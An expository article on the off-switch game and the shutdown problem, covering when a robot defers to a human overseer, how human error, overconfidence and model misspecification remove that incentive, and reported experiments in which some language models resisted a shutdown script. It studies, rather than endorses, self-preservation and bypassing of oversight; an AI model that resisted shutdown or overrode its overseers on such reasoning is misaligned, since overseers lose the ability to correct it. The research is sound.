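# When the off-switch result fails: robot overconfidence and irrational human overseers

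## The off-switch game and what it proves

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a robot and a person who can turn it off. The robot can disable its off switch or leave it working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot trying to maximise a human's utility, without knowing exactly what that utility is, expects to do at least as well by leaving the switch working and letting the human decide, provided the human decides correctly.

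The robot has a reason to accept shutdown because the human's decision gives it information. If she stops an action, the action was bad for her, and a robot that serves her is better off not taking it. This reason is only as strong as the information is useful to the robot, and it disappears when the robot can learn nothing useful from her decision.

### Fixed goals, corrigibility and assistance games

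A capable machine with a goal has an incentive to keep its power on, which complicates Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which it can't fetch if it's dead. Even without any fear of death, a robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it is more likely to succeed if it stays on.

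Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent maximising almost any utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) has a reason to resist having its goal changed, and perhaps to deceive the people trying to change it. They add that understanding the programmers better does not help. Even if the agent knows its makers meant to give it a different goal, switching to that goal would score badly by the goal it has now.

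How much this establishes is in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that staying on can serve one while working against another, such as respect for what people prefer. Inferring that an agent will resist shutdown because survival is useful for one goal therefore requires premises about what its goals are and how it weighs them.

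Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence limited. In the most extensive experiment, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, along with Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. A DeepMind team later removed the behaviour in three models just by explaining how to shut down. These results are weak evidence about catastrophe, as Thorstad argues, but they are better evidence that a system with a task and no clear instructions about the off switch may treat the switch as an obstacle to the task.

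Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigible* for a system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resisting. Under their full definition, the system also must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should repair a broken safety measure or at least report it, and must keep itself correctable as it modifies itself or builds successors.

Their own attempt at a solution shows why this is hard. They gave an agent its ordinary goal until somebody pressed the shutdown button, and a separate reward for shutting down after that. If the reward is too small, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, even by doing something alarming. Balancing the two exactly leaves the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. More recently, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents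 a way to convert a goal so that the agent shuts down when the button is pressed and neither blocks the press nor provokes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a robot with a positive reason to keep its switch, rather than an indifferent one.

The off-switch game is a kind of assistance game, the term *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) uses for a setting first known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The human and the robot both try to maximize the human's utility function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what she might want, and updates it based on what she does.

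Uncertainty about its objective affects a robot's behaviour only if the robot can still learn more about that objective. Russell notes that a robot that can never learn more may as well average the possible objectives and pursue the result as though it were certain. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn from whether the human switches it off.

### The rules

The off-switch game has two players, a robot R and a human H, and one action that R might take. Only H knows the action's value to her, Ua. R may be uncertain about her preferences or about the facts. For example, it may know what she likes but be unaware of a fact that makes the action disastrous.

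R moves first and has three options. It can bypass H by taking the action without giving her the chance to stop it, whether by disabling the switch or in some other way. It can defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to approve it or switch R off. Or it can switch itself off. If the action happens, both players receive Ua, and otherwise both receive 0.

| R's move | H would approve | H would stop it |
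|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Ua | Ua |
| Defer | Ua | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle row depends on H. Let π(Ua) be the probability that she lets the action proceed when its value to her is Ua, and let E[·] be an average weighted by R's own beliefs. Bypassing is then worth E[Ua] to R, switching itself off is worth 0, and deferring is worth E[π(Ua)Ua]. The incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of the two alternatives:

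Δ = E[π(Ua)Ua] − max(E[Ua], 0)

When Δ is positive, R prefers to leave the decision with H. When Δ is negative, R prefers to act alone if E[Ua] is positive and to do nothing if E[Ua] is negative.

### The theorem

A rational human in this game approves an action exactly when it is not harmful by her own preferences, so π(Ua) is 1 when Ua is zero or more and 0 when Ua is negative. With such a human, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if R thinks Ua could be either positive or negative (Theorem 1 of the paper).

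For the first half, look at what deferring pays case by case. If the action is good, H approves and R gets Ua. If it is bad, she stops it and R gets 0. Deferring therefore pays max(Ua, 0) whatever Ua turns out to be, and

Δ = E[max(Ua, 0)] − max(E[Ua], 0)

Since max(Ua, 0) is always at least Ua and at least 0, its average is at least the average of Ua and at least 0. The average of max(Ua, 0) is therefore at least the larger of those two, so Δ is at least zero.

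For the second half, split R's expectations into good and bad cases. Let G be the expected gain from the good ones, E[max(Ua, 0)], and let L be the expected loss from the bad ones, E[max(−Ua, 0)], written as a positive number. Bypassing takes the good with the bad and is worth G − L. Deferring keeps the good and drops the bad, so it is worth G. It beats bypassing by L and beats switching off by G, and the smaller of these margins is the incentive:

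Δ = min(G, L)

Both G and L are above zero whenever R gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. If R rules out either possibility, Δ is zero and deferring only ties with the best alternative. Any amount of doubt is enough, so a robot that is 99% sure the action is good still gains by asking, though the gain shrinks as the expected loss L shrinks.

### Why the switch has to carry information

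Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a known theorem about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent must choose among some acts f, and before choosing it can learn, at no cost, which of several possible pieces of evidence e is true. Then

Σ p(e) · max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f]

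where each maximum runs over the available acts. The left side is the value of learning first and choosing afterwards, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Whichever act looks best now will still be available after every piece of evidence, and its average value across them is what it was at the start. Picking the best act separately for each piece of evidence can only match that or improve on it.

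In the off-switch game, the evidence is H's reply. If H approves, R learns that Ua is not negative and should go ahead. If H refuses, R learns that Ua is negative and should do nothing. The rules of the game produce these same actions, so deferring to a rational human has the same value as learning from her.

As Neth points out, when the robot R defers to the human H, it learns her decision but also gives up the choice, since it cannot go ahead if she refuses. If H is rational, this leaves R no worse off, because R would never want to overrule her.

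Compare a switch that works at random, like a bolt of lightning that might knock the robot out. Suppose the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p that has nothing to do with Ua. Waiting is then worth p · E[Ua], which lies somewhere between 0 and E[Ua] and so can never beat the better of the two. At best R is indifferent. The general formula separates this part of the payoff from the part that H's judgement adds:

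E[π(Ua)Ua] = E[π(Ua)] · E[Ua] + Cov(π(Ua), Ua)

The first term on the right is what a random switch with the same approval rate would give. The second, the covariance, measures how closely H's approval follows the value of the action. Any gain from leaving the switch with H must come from the covariance, so if it is zero, Δ cannot be positive.

### The hotel

Neth retells a numerical example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. R is H's personal assistant and is deciding whether to book her into an expensive hotel. It does not know how she would weigh the comfort against the price. It believes the value of booking is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60.

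R believes there is a 60% chance that the booking is good for H, worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that it is bad, worth −20 on average. Booking without asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10. If R asks first, H approves the booking if it is good and refuses it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. Doing nothing is worth 0. The incentive to defer is Δ = 18 − 10 = 8, which equals the expected loss that H's veto removes.

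Without the chance to ask, R would book, like a robot that was certain the hotel was worth 10. Suppose instead that R can ask, and H still approves 60% of the time but decides by a random draw. Waiting for her is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so R does better by booking without her. Her approval rate is the same in both cases, and the gap of 12 between 18 and 6 is the covariance.

A robot inclined to do nothing also has an incentive to ask. Suppose R's belief runs from −60 to 40 instead. Booking is now worth −10, so a robot that could not ask would not book the hotel. Asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, and Δ is again 8. The gain now comes from the good bookings that R would otherwise have missed.

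### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because the game leaves out so much. R decides once, H answers once, and nothing carries over to later decisions. Feedback is free, meaning that an approved action yields the same utility as it would have without asking. Any utility lost by asking is subtracted from Δ, so if answering the question reduced H's utility by more than 8, R would book the hotel without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results need free feedback.

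The result depends heavily on H knowing the action's value, including any relevant facts, and judging it correctly every time. Garber and colleagues drop the first assumption and prove that when R has seen something H has not, the best joint plan can have R act without her approval, even if she is perfectly rational. Wängberg and colleagues (2017) address the second in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, where they say that whether the robot defers depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the human's. Theorem 1 assumes the robot is fully confident in the human's decision.

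Her decision must also be R's only source of information about Ua. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, R might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide alone.

Neth identifies further assumptions about how R reasons. Good's theorem holds for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by the standard rule of conditional probability. Some decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes allow an agent to turn down free information. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine may reasonably doubt that it will always update exactly. How far this damages Theorem 1 depends on whether R still has to choose after hearing H's reply. Neth's objection applies if it does. If the reply instead takes effect automatically, deferring to a rational human is at least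 as good as either alternative for every possible value of Ua, and R needs no special decision theory to see that.

The remaining assumptions concern what the designers built. R's objective must be H's utility, because the proof gives both players the same payoff in every cell of the table. R also needs the right prior. If H is rational and asking H loses no utility, any prior that gives some probability to both signs of Ua makes Δ positive. If asking loses some utility or H sometimes errs, the size of Δ matters too, and R calculates it from its own beliefs. Designers who used uncertainty because they could not write down H's utility function must then write down a good prior over it, which Neth presumes is just as hard.

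## How confidence and human error together remove the incentive

Confidence alone never gives the robot R a reason to bypass a rational human H. As R becomes more certain, the incentive to defer, Δ, shrinks towards zero but never falls below it. A robot that is certain the hotel is worth 40 to H expects her to approve it, so asking and booking outright are both worth 40 and the robot is indifferent between them. Bypassing is strictly better only if asking lowers the expected value, either because H sometimes gives the wrong answer or because asking itself has a drawback.

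Indifference offers little protection, because an indifferent robot will prefer to bypass H if it expects her to make any mistake about the action in question.

### The certain robot and the toddler

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as Corollary 1: if R is certain of H's preferences, deferring is optimal only if H is rational. Since R now treats Ua, the action's value to H, as a known number, it can work out exactly what her mistakes would cost. With π as the probability that H approves the action,

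Δ = −Ua(1 − π) if Ua is zero or more

Δ = Uaπ if Ua is negative

The published equation swaps the two cases. When the action is good, R loses Ua each time H wrongly stops it. When the action is bad, R could switch itself off for a payoff of 0, but if it asks, it takes a loss each time H wrongly approves. R can't gain by asking in either case. If R is sure that the hotel is worth 40 and expects H to refuse it by mistake 5% of the time, asking lowers R's expected payoff by 2.

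The same paper gives an example in which this behaviour is clearly right. A self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, and a responsible car would not offer the child a prominent button for turning it off. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school. If something were wrong with its driving, the toddler would struggle to understand the problem, let alone respond properly. The argument rests on the toddler's limited reasoning, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

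A negative Δ is therefore not always a fault in the robot. But R calculates Δ from its own estimates of the action's value and H's reliability, so a robot that mistook a competent adult for a toddler would reason the same way.

### A normal belief and a noisy human

Most robots would be somewhere between complete certainty and the wide-open belief of the first hotel example. To study these cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that R's belief about Ua is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that H follows a logistic rule:

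π(Ua) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Ua/β))

The parameter β measures how noisy the human's decisions are. As β approaches zero she becomes rational, and as it grows without limit she approves half of all actions, whatever their value. At values in between, she is nearly always right when a lot is at stake but often wrong when little is.

Theorem 2 then gives the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which is how fast H's chance of approving rises as the action gets better. C is the event that H overrules R's best guess. If μ is positive, R would have acted, and C means H stops it. If μ is negative, R would have done nothing, and C means H lets the action go ahead.

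The proof uses a standard identity for a normally distributed variable X, E[X·f(X)] = E[X]·E[f(X)] + σ²E[f′(X)]. Substituting π for f splits the value of deferring into μE[π] and σ²E[π′]. Subtracting the larger of μ and 0 gives the formula above. The term σ²E[π′] is the covariance between H's approval and the action's value. The term |μ|Pr(C) is what R would expect to lose if H intervened just as often but independently of Ua.

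As R grows more confident, σ shrinks and the first term goes to zero, but the second term remains as long as μ is not zero and H is noisy. For example, with μ = 10 and β = 10, a nearly certain R expects H to refuse a good action about 27% of the time, and Δ approaches −2.7.

Increasing β also shrinks the first term, because the slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/(4β). Meanwhile, Pr(C) moves towards one half, so Δ approaches −|μ|/2, or −5 in this example. The exception is a robot with μ = 0, which prefers to defer at any level of noise because it has no best guess for H to overrule.

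Uncertainty can make up for noise in H's decisions. For any fixed μ and β, a large enough σ makes Δ positive again, because the covariance keeps growing with σ while the second term can't exceed |μ|. The slope must still be positive on average, because no amount of uncertainty would make deferring worthwhile if H were on average more likely to stop an action the better it was.

For the logistic human, the average slope equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. The product π(1 − π) is small when H's answer is easy to predict, so R has little reason to ask a human who almost always says yes or almost always says no.

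### Any belief and any pattern of error

A robot's beliefs need not be normally distributed, and people can make mistakes even when the decision matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* allows for both. Wängberg and colleagues model an erring human as a rational one who maximises her utility with some probability and otherwise minimises it. Because she has only two options, minimising her utility is the same as picking the wrong one.

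They reduce R's decision to five statistics:

- P(U≥0), the probability that the action is good or neutral;
- e⁺, the action's average value when it is good;
- e⁻, its average value when it is bad, a negative number;
- r⁺, the chance that H judges correctly when the action is good;
- r⁻, the chance that H judges correctly when it is bad.

Deferring is worth P(U≥0)r⁺e⁺ + P(U<0)(1 − r⁻)e⁻. Bypassing is worth P(U≥0)e⁺ + P(U<0)e⁻. Subtracting the first from the second, R prefers bypassing to deferring when

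P(U≥0)(1 − r⁺)e⁺ + P(U<0)r⁻e⁻ > 0

This expression follows the paper's proof because the printed theorem and corollary contain errors. The first term is the good H would block by mistake. The second is negative, and its size is the harm she would correctly prevent. R bypasses her when it expects the blocked good to outweigh the prevented harm.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that a human who minimises her own utility is unrealistic. The objection matters little for a single yes-or-no decision, because the calculation uses only the probability of a wrong answer.

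A more serious limitation is that r⁺ and r⁻ are probabilities, which don't reflect how much is lost in each mistake. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 2 or 98, and H always blocks the first and always approves the second. She judges half of the good actions correctly, so the formula gives deferring a value of 25, half of the average of 50. Deferring is actually worth 49, because her mistakes lose only 1 on average. The five statistics are enough when H's error rate depends only on whether the action is good or bad. If it also depends on how good or bad the action is, R has to weight each mistake by the amount lost.

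### How much error the robot will tolerate

Now let H make mistakes at a single rate ε, whether the action is good or bad. As before, G is R's expected gain from the good outcomes and L its expected loss from the bad ones. Deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. It beats bypassing, worth G − L, by L − ε(G + L), and it beats switching off, worth 0, by G − ε(G + L). The incentive to defer is the smaller margin:

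Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L)

R therefore defers only if

ε < min(G, L) / (G + L)

G + L is the average size of the stake, whether the action turns out well or badly, so ε(G + L) is the average amount lost to H's mistakes. The threshold is at most one half, and it reaches one half only when G and L are equal.

Each range in the table represents a belief that spreads its probability evenly over that range, as in the hotel example. Neth uses the range from −10 to 90 for a robot that is already quite sure H will like the hotel.

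| R's belief about Ua | G | L | Δ if H never errs | Δ if H errs 2% of the time | R defers if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 7.48 | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.32 | about 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | −0.98 | about 0.01% |
| Certain of 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |

The human error rate R can tolerate falls much faster than R's doubt. From the first row to the second, the probability of a bad booking falls by a factor of four, from 40% to 10%, but the tolerable error rate falls by a factor of about 25, because the remaining bad outcomes are also milder, losing 5 on average instead of 20.

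The size of the possible losses matters as much as their probability, so a small chance of disaster can give a robot good reason to defer even to a very unreliable human. For example, a robot might give an action a 90% chance of being worth 50 and a 10% chance of being worth −400. It is as sure that the action is good as the robot in the second row is, but its G is 45 and its L is 40, so it would defer to a human who was wrong up to 47% of the time.

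The threshold also depends on the form that H's mistakes take. If a robot is certain the action is good, its expected loss from deferring to the logistic human is Ua/(1 + exp(Ua/β)). This loss peaks at about 0.28β, when Ua is about 1.28β, and shrinks as Ua rises further. With β = 10, it peaks at 2.8 and is below 0.01 when the action is worth 100. With a fixed error rate ε, the expected loss is instead εUa, so a 1% error rate gives a loss of 1 when the action is worth 100 and 1,000 when it is worth 100,000. The logistic model therefore favours deference more when decisions are important. It fits an adult who is careless about small things better than the toddler, who may be just as likely to press the switch on a motorway as in a car park.

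Some of H's apparent errors may come from how R asks for her preferences. Benavoli and colleagues show that a person forced to choose between two options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. In their model, R learns H's utility from her stated preferences. They prove that when her rationality is limited, R stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about that utility. A system that outputs only a single best estimate of what she wants is equivalent, for this purpose, to the certain robot in Corollary 1.

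### Misleading answers and unwanted information

Neth uses the belief from −10 to 90 to argue that shutdown is not guaranteed even if R reasons perfectly. The channel between R and H may be noisy, so R occasionally hears "no" when H said "yes". H may also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or answer strategically. If R puts the chance of a misleading answer above about 1.2%, it books the hotel without asking. If R is more confident, as in the table's third row, a much smaller error rate gives the same result.

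Suppose H's error rate is 2% and R asks anyway. If H refuses, R concludes that there is about an 84% chance she really doesn't want the hotel. But a good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5, so R still expects booking to be worth about 2.8 and would overrule her if it could. In Neth's example, hearing her answer and then choosing is therefore worth 40, the same as not hearing it, while being bound by her answer is worth slightly less. Good's theorem about the value of information still holds for this robot, but it doesn't imply that the robot should let someone else decide.

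One possible fix is to build R to ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Neth doubts this would always be feasible, and points out that it would handicap R in any task that requires an accurate model of people, such as the negotiation game *Diplomacy*.

A different reply is that R *should* overrule H in cases like this, since it expects her to benefit. Neth accepts that R is rational given its own beliefs. But its reasoning looks acceptable to an outside observer only if its prior is reasonable, which brings back the problem of choosing a good prior.

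Even if failures to defer are rare, Neth argues that one could be catastrophic if it is irreversible. He borrows an example from Russell in which a robot carries out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Under the error-rate formula, this worry applies to robots that assign almost no probability to the harm. A robot that gave real weight to the possibility that people would hate an orange sky would have a large L, and would ask even a fairly unreliable H.

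Neth's second argument concerns the agents mentioned earlier that may turn down free information because they give extra weight to worst cases or doubt their own updating. The first kind is reluctant because new evidence might mislead it, and it gives that possibility extra weight. Theories that replace exact probabilities with ranges can lead to the same reluctance. Designers could avoid building such agents, but many people are sensitive to risk and might want their machines to be too.

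A machine's doubt about whether it will update correctly is harder to eliminate by design. Neth notes that approximate updating is not enough for Good's theorem to hold, and that a sufficiently advanced machine would know that it is a physical system whose updating could go wrong.

The argument from misleading answers is stronger than the argument from doubt about updating. It applies even if H's answer takes effect automatically, and it requires only a confident robot and an ordinary rate of human error. Doubt about updating guarantees at least one situation in which R would refuse to learn, but does not establish how often such situations arise.

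### A rational human who knows less

Even a human who never makes a mistake can lack information that R has. Garber and colleagues show what follows with a game about deleting files. H's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. R has some code for deleting the files, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only R knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

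| H's computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If R always asks, H learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she approves it. The four cases are equally likely, so always asking yields an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

R can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. H still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, but her refusal now prevents the crash worth −5 without also blocking the legacy code worth +3. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues state that this is the only optimal plan, so R bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

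Part of the gain under this plan comes from H inferring from R's question that the code is modern. She couldn't infer this if R asked about everything. If R could tell her which code it had, she could approve exactly the two compatible combinations, and always deferring would yield (3 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that R can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if it has observed nothing relevant that H doesn't already know.

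A partial improvement, such as giving H better information, can make R defer to her less. In a second version of the game, H's system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A, which works on 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which works on 1.1 and 2.0. When H can see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for R always to ask, for a payoff of 1. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for R to run type A code immediately and ask only about type B, for a payoff of 4/3. The better information makes H more useful in the type B cases, but she can use it fully only if she can infer from R's question that the code is type B. Giving R less information, or a slightly richer way to send messages, can also make it defer less.

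These results don't depend entirely on such inferences, since Garber and colleagues find that giving H more information can reduce R's deference even when H ignores what R's question implies. But the payoffs in these games are all H's, so within the model she gains each time R bypasses her. Garber and colleagues worry about the loss of deference because a payoff function may leave out part of what she cares about.

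In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), the human loses when the robot doesn't ask. A warehouse robot has detected that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which makes its planned high-speed grasp worth −840 to the operator. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard and a 70% chance that the grasp is safe and worth 430, so she expects it to be worth +49. If she treats the robot's question as routine, she will approve the grasp. The robot predicts this, and since asking carries a penalty of 100, it goes ahead without asking and the shelf comes down.

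If the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she treats the question as a warning and stops the grasp. If the robot thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop it, it then has reason to ask. Tong also shows that she can learn from repeated accidents to be more suspicious.

The harm depends partly on the rules of Tong's game, in which the robot can only act or ask. In the original off-switch game, the robot could also switch itself off, and would do so if it expected the grasp to be bad on balance and asking to be useless. Tong adds that an off-switch can fail because of how the human interprets the robot's question, even when the robot has unfavorable information that she would want to know.

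Designers could also stop relying on the value of H's answer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving deference a separate place in the robot's objective, so that the robot would wait for H regardless of how much she knows or how reliably she judges, even if it expected her to be wrong. The paper also proves that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are logically independent in general.

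## When the robot is confidently wrong

A confident robot can help or harm H by bypassing her, depending on whether its beliefs are calibrated. Beliefs are calibrated when the probabilities the robot assigns match how often things turn out to be true. Suppose R gives each of a hundred bookings a 90% chance of being good for H. Its confidence is justified if about ninety are good, but if only sixty are, R will sometimes bypass her when it should have asked.

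### Two mistaken beliefs about the hotel

Suppose the value of booking the hotel is really spread evenly from −40 to 60, and H gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Deferring is worth 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7, and booking without asking is worth 10. But R believes the range is −10 to 90, so it calculates that deferring is worth 0.95 × 40.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 38.45 and booking without asking is worth 40. R therefore books without asking, and H gets 10 on average instead of 16.7.

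R can make the same choice even when its range is right, if it overestimates how often H errs. If it thinks she errs 40% of the time, it expects only 0.6 × 18 − 0.4 × 8 = 7.6 from deferring. That is less than the 10 it expects from booking, so it books, and H again loses 6.7.

H loses less from the opposite mistake. If the true range is −10 to 90 and R believes it is −40 to 60, R asks when it should have booked. If H errs 5% of the time, H gets 38.45 on average instead of 40, a loss of 1.55.

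Overconfidence also keeps the robot from getting evidence of its mistake. Given the true range, H would want to refuse 40% of such bookings, but R expects her to want to refuse only 10%. A few dozen answers from H would reveal the error, but R gets none if it books without asking.

### A sign error

More answers would not help if R were wrong about how to interpret them. This is model misspecification, an error in what R was built to assume. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs several small games in which such an error removes R's reason to obey a shutdown instruction.

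In the simplest game, R chooses between a safe path, always worth 1 to H, and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky path is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only H knows which. H recommends a path, and R decides whether to follow her advice. R assumes that she recommends the better path at least 99% of the time.

A robot with the correct formula follows her recommendation. It takes the risky path when θ is 0 and the safe path when θ is 1, for an average of 1.5.

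With probability 10%, however, a programming mistake reverses a sign, and R uses 2 + 52θ instead. The risky path now appears to be worth 2 or 54, both better than 1. R is still uncertain about θ and still learns about it from H, but nothing it could learn would change its choice. In terms of the off-switch game, R's expected loss L from choosing the risky path is zero, so R has nothing to gain from H's advice.

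The faulty formula does no harm when θ is 0, because the risky path is then better. When θ is 1, H loses 50. The faulty formula and a θ of 1 occur together in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% earn at most 2 each and so add at most 1.9 to the average, which means the game's expected value is negative whatever H recommends. If she always gives the best advice, it is −1.05.

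The result depends on the size of the loss and the chance of a bug. With the same payoffs, H would break even at a sign error probability of about 5.9%. Below that, she would gain on average even without a working switch. Carey's game proves that a robot uncertain about H's preferences can still be dangerous to run, but it gives no estimate of how often real systems would contain an error this bad.

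Carey then adds a shutdown button. Partway along the risky path, R reaches a state where H can tell it to shut down, for a payoff of 0. The faulty robot treats this instruction as more evidence about θ. Since it expects a payoff of at least 2 from continuing, it carries on, and the average payoff is still negative.

Next, Carey has the programmers hard-code R to obey any shutdown instruction it receives in that state. H can now recommend the safe path and shut R down if it reaches the button anyway. This plan yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. H can raise the average to 1.45 by allowing the risky path whenever θ is 0.

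This protection disappears if R can reach the end of the risky path without passing through the state where the button works. The faulty robot sees no good reason for H to shut it down, but it knows that she occasionally makes mistakes. It therefore bypasses the button to avoid an accidental shutdown, and the game's value is negative again.

According to Carey, this result differs from the earlier theorems because they assume that R's beliefs are correct, given the evidence. The faulty robot starts with the right probabilities for θ, but it interprets H's advice using the wrong reward formula, so its conclusions about θ can stay wrong however much advice it gets.

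### Paying the robot to shut down

One possible repair is to reward R for shutting down. Carey adds 100 to R's objective for shutdown, although shutdown is worth nothing to H. The faulty robot now goes to the button and shuts down, but so does the working robot, since 100 is more than it could earn by doing its job. H avoids the loss of 50 but gains nothing, so the game is worth zero.

Under utility indifference, a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, R's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would have expected from continuing. Carey tests a simple version that calculates this reward once R has reached the button. If going around the button reduces R's reward by 0.01, the faulty robot goes to the button and H can shut it down. If going around increases R's reward by 0.01, perhaps because R can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button and H is again exposed to the loss of 50.

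Designers could instead keep R exactly indifferent at every step, but R would then often have no preferred action. Letting H break the ties would make R defer to her whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and so would remove much of the point of giving it autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

Soares and colleagues had already found other problems with a more complete version. To balance the agent's ordinary utility function, U_N, against the one that rewards shutdown, U_S, they add a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first action a:

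f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction makes the two cases equal in expected value. For any first action a, the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | no press, a], so it plans as though nobody will ever press the button. If somebody does press it, the agent will shut down, but it won't accept even a tiny loss to make sure any machinery it builds will shut down too.

The correction also gives the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. Building a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails raises that to 10, because the button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. An agent that couldn't reach the button might respond to bad luck by threatening to do damage, so that people would press it.

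Soares and colleagues set five conditions for a solution to the shutdown problem. Carey's games violate the first four:

| Condition | Where it fails in Carey's games |
|---|---|
| The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button | The faulty robot treats the instruction as advice |
| It has no incentive to prevent the press | The robot goes around the button, even with the indifference payment if doing so earns 0.01 |
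| It has no incentive to cause the press | The robot receives 100 for shutting down |
| It creates other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | The same detours, if going around the button represents removing the parts that carry out shutdown |

The remaining condition is that the agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal. The reward of 100 violates this too, because it makes a working robot abandon a useful task.

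### Obedience with an incomplete model

A sign error is an extreme fault. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a more ordinary one, in which the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In each round, H gives R an order, and R can follow it or choose another action. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as the price and comfort of a hotel. Only H knows the weights, and she sometimes orders an action that isn't the best one.

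If R's model is correct, inferring the weights and acting on them does at least as well as always obeying. When H is not perfectly rational, R eventually does better this way than by obeying, and the more mistakes she makes, the larger the gain. As R learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

Milli and colleagues also ran simulations in which R had the wrong list of features. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct list, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. For example, a hotel assistant that considers price and comfort but not noise would see H's refusal of a cheap, comfortable room above a nightclub as a mistake. Milli and colleagues therefore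 recommend erring towards a more complex model.

They also examine what happens when R misjudges how often H errs, as in the second hotel example. The effect depends on R's method of inference. Some of their robots use a maximum likelihood estimate, which picks the weights that make H's orders most probable and ignores prior beliefs. For these robots, misjudging the noise in H's orders rescales all the weights together and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, provided her errors follow the pattern R assumes. If a robot uses a prior, the ranking can change, because the noisier it thinks her orders are, the more it relies on the prior. That robot would perform best if its assumptions were correct, but it is more sensitive to wrong ones.

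The maximum likelihood robot also provides a test for missing features. This robot follows H's first order if any set of weights would make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues therefore have R obey for an initial period (ten orders in their simulations) and check whether weights fitted to each order alone would reproduce that order. If the weights often fail to do so, R's model is probably missing something, and R keeps obeying. Otherwise, R starts acting on its own estimates. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing.

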